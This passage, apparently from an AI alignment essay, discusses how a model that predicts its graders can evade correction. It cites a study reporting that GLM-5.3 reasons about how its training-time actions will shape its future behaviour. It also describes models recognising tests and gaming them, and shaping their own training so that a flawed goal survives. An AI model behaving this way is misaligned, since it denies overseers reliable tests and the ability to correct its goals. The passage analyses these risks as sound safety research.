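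This kind of mistake is also harder to find and correct. Parents can notice that a child likes cola too much, but a model that predicts its graders well may give the intended answer every time they look, so training never penalises it. Wheaton's remedy of varied examples does not help if the grader marks all of them. Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training may then teach the model only what graders reward in those situations, and that tests of its behaviour will be less informative for the same reason. Tests that use training to change a model's beliefs about the grader may avoid part of this problem. Tests that only state the grader's preference are less reliable, because models sometimes recognise them as tests and choose whatever they predict will score well.

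A model can also reason about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account. Nobody had asked it to, and the tasks did not mention training. In these examples, it seems to have been protecting goals that it believed its developers shared.

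This kind of reasoning could help developers, because a model that wants to be honest would have a reason not to let training teach it to cheat. But it also undermines part of Wheaton's case. Wheaton expects training to correct a flawed idea of the intended goal because the model keeps losing reward for acting on it. If the model chooses its actions according to what they will teach it, it could avoid the mistakes that would lead to a correction, and keep the flawed idea while sincerely believing that it is doing what its developers want.
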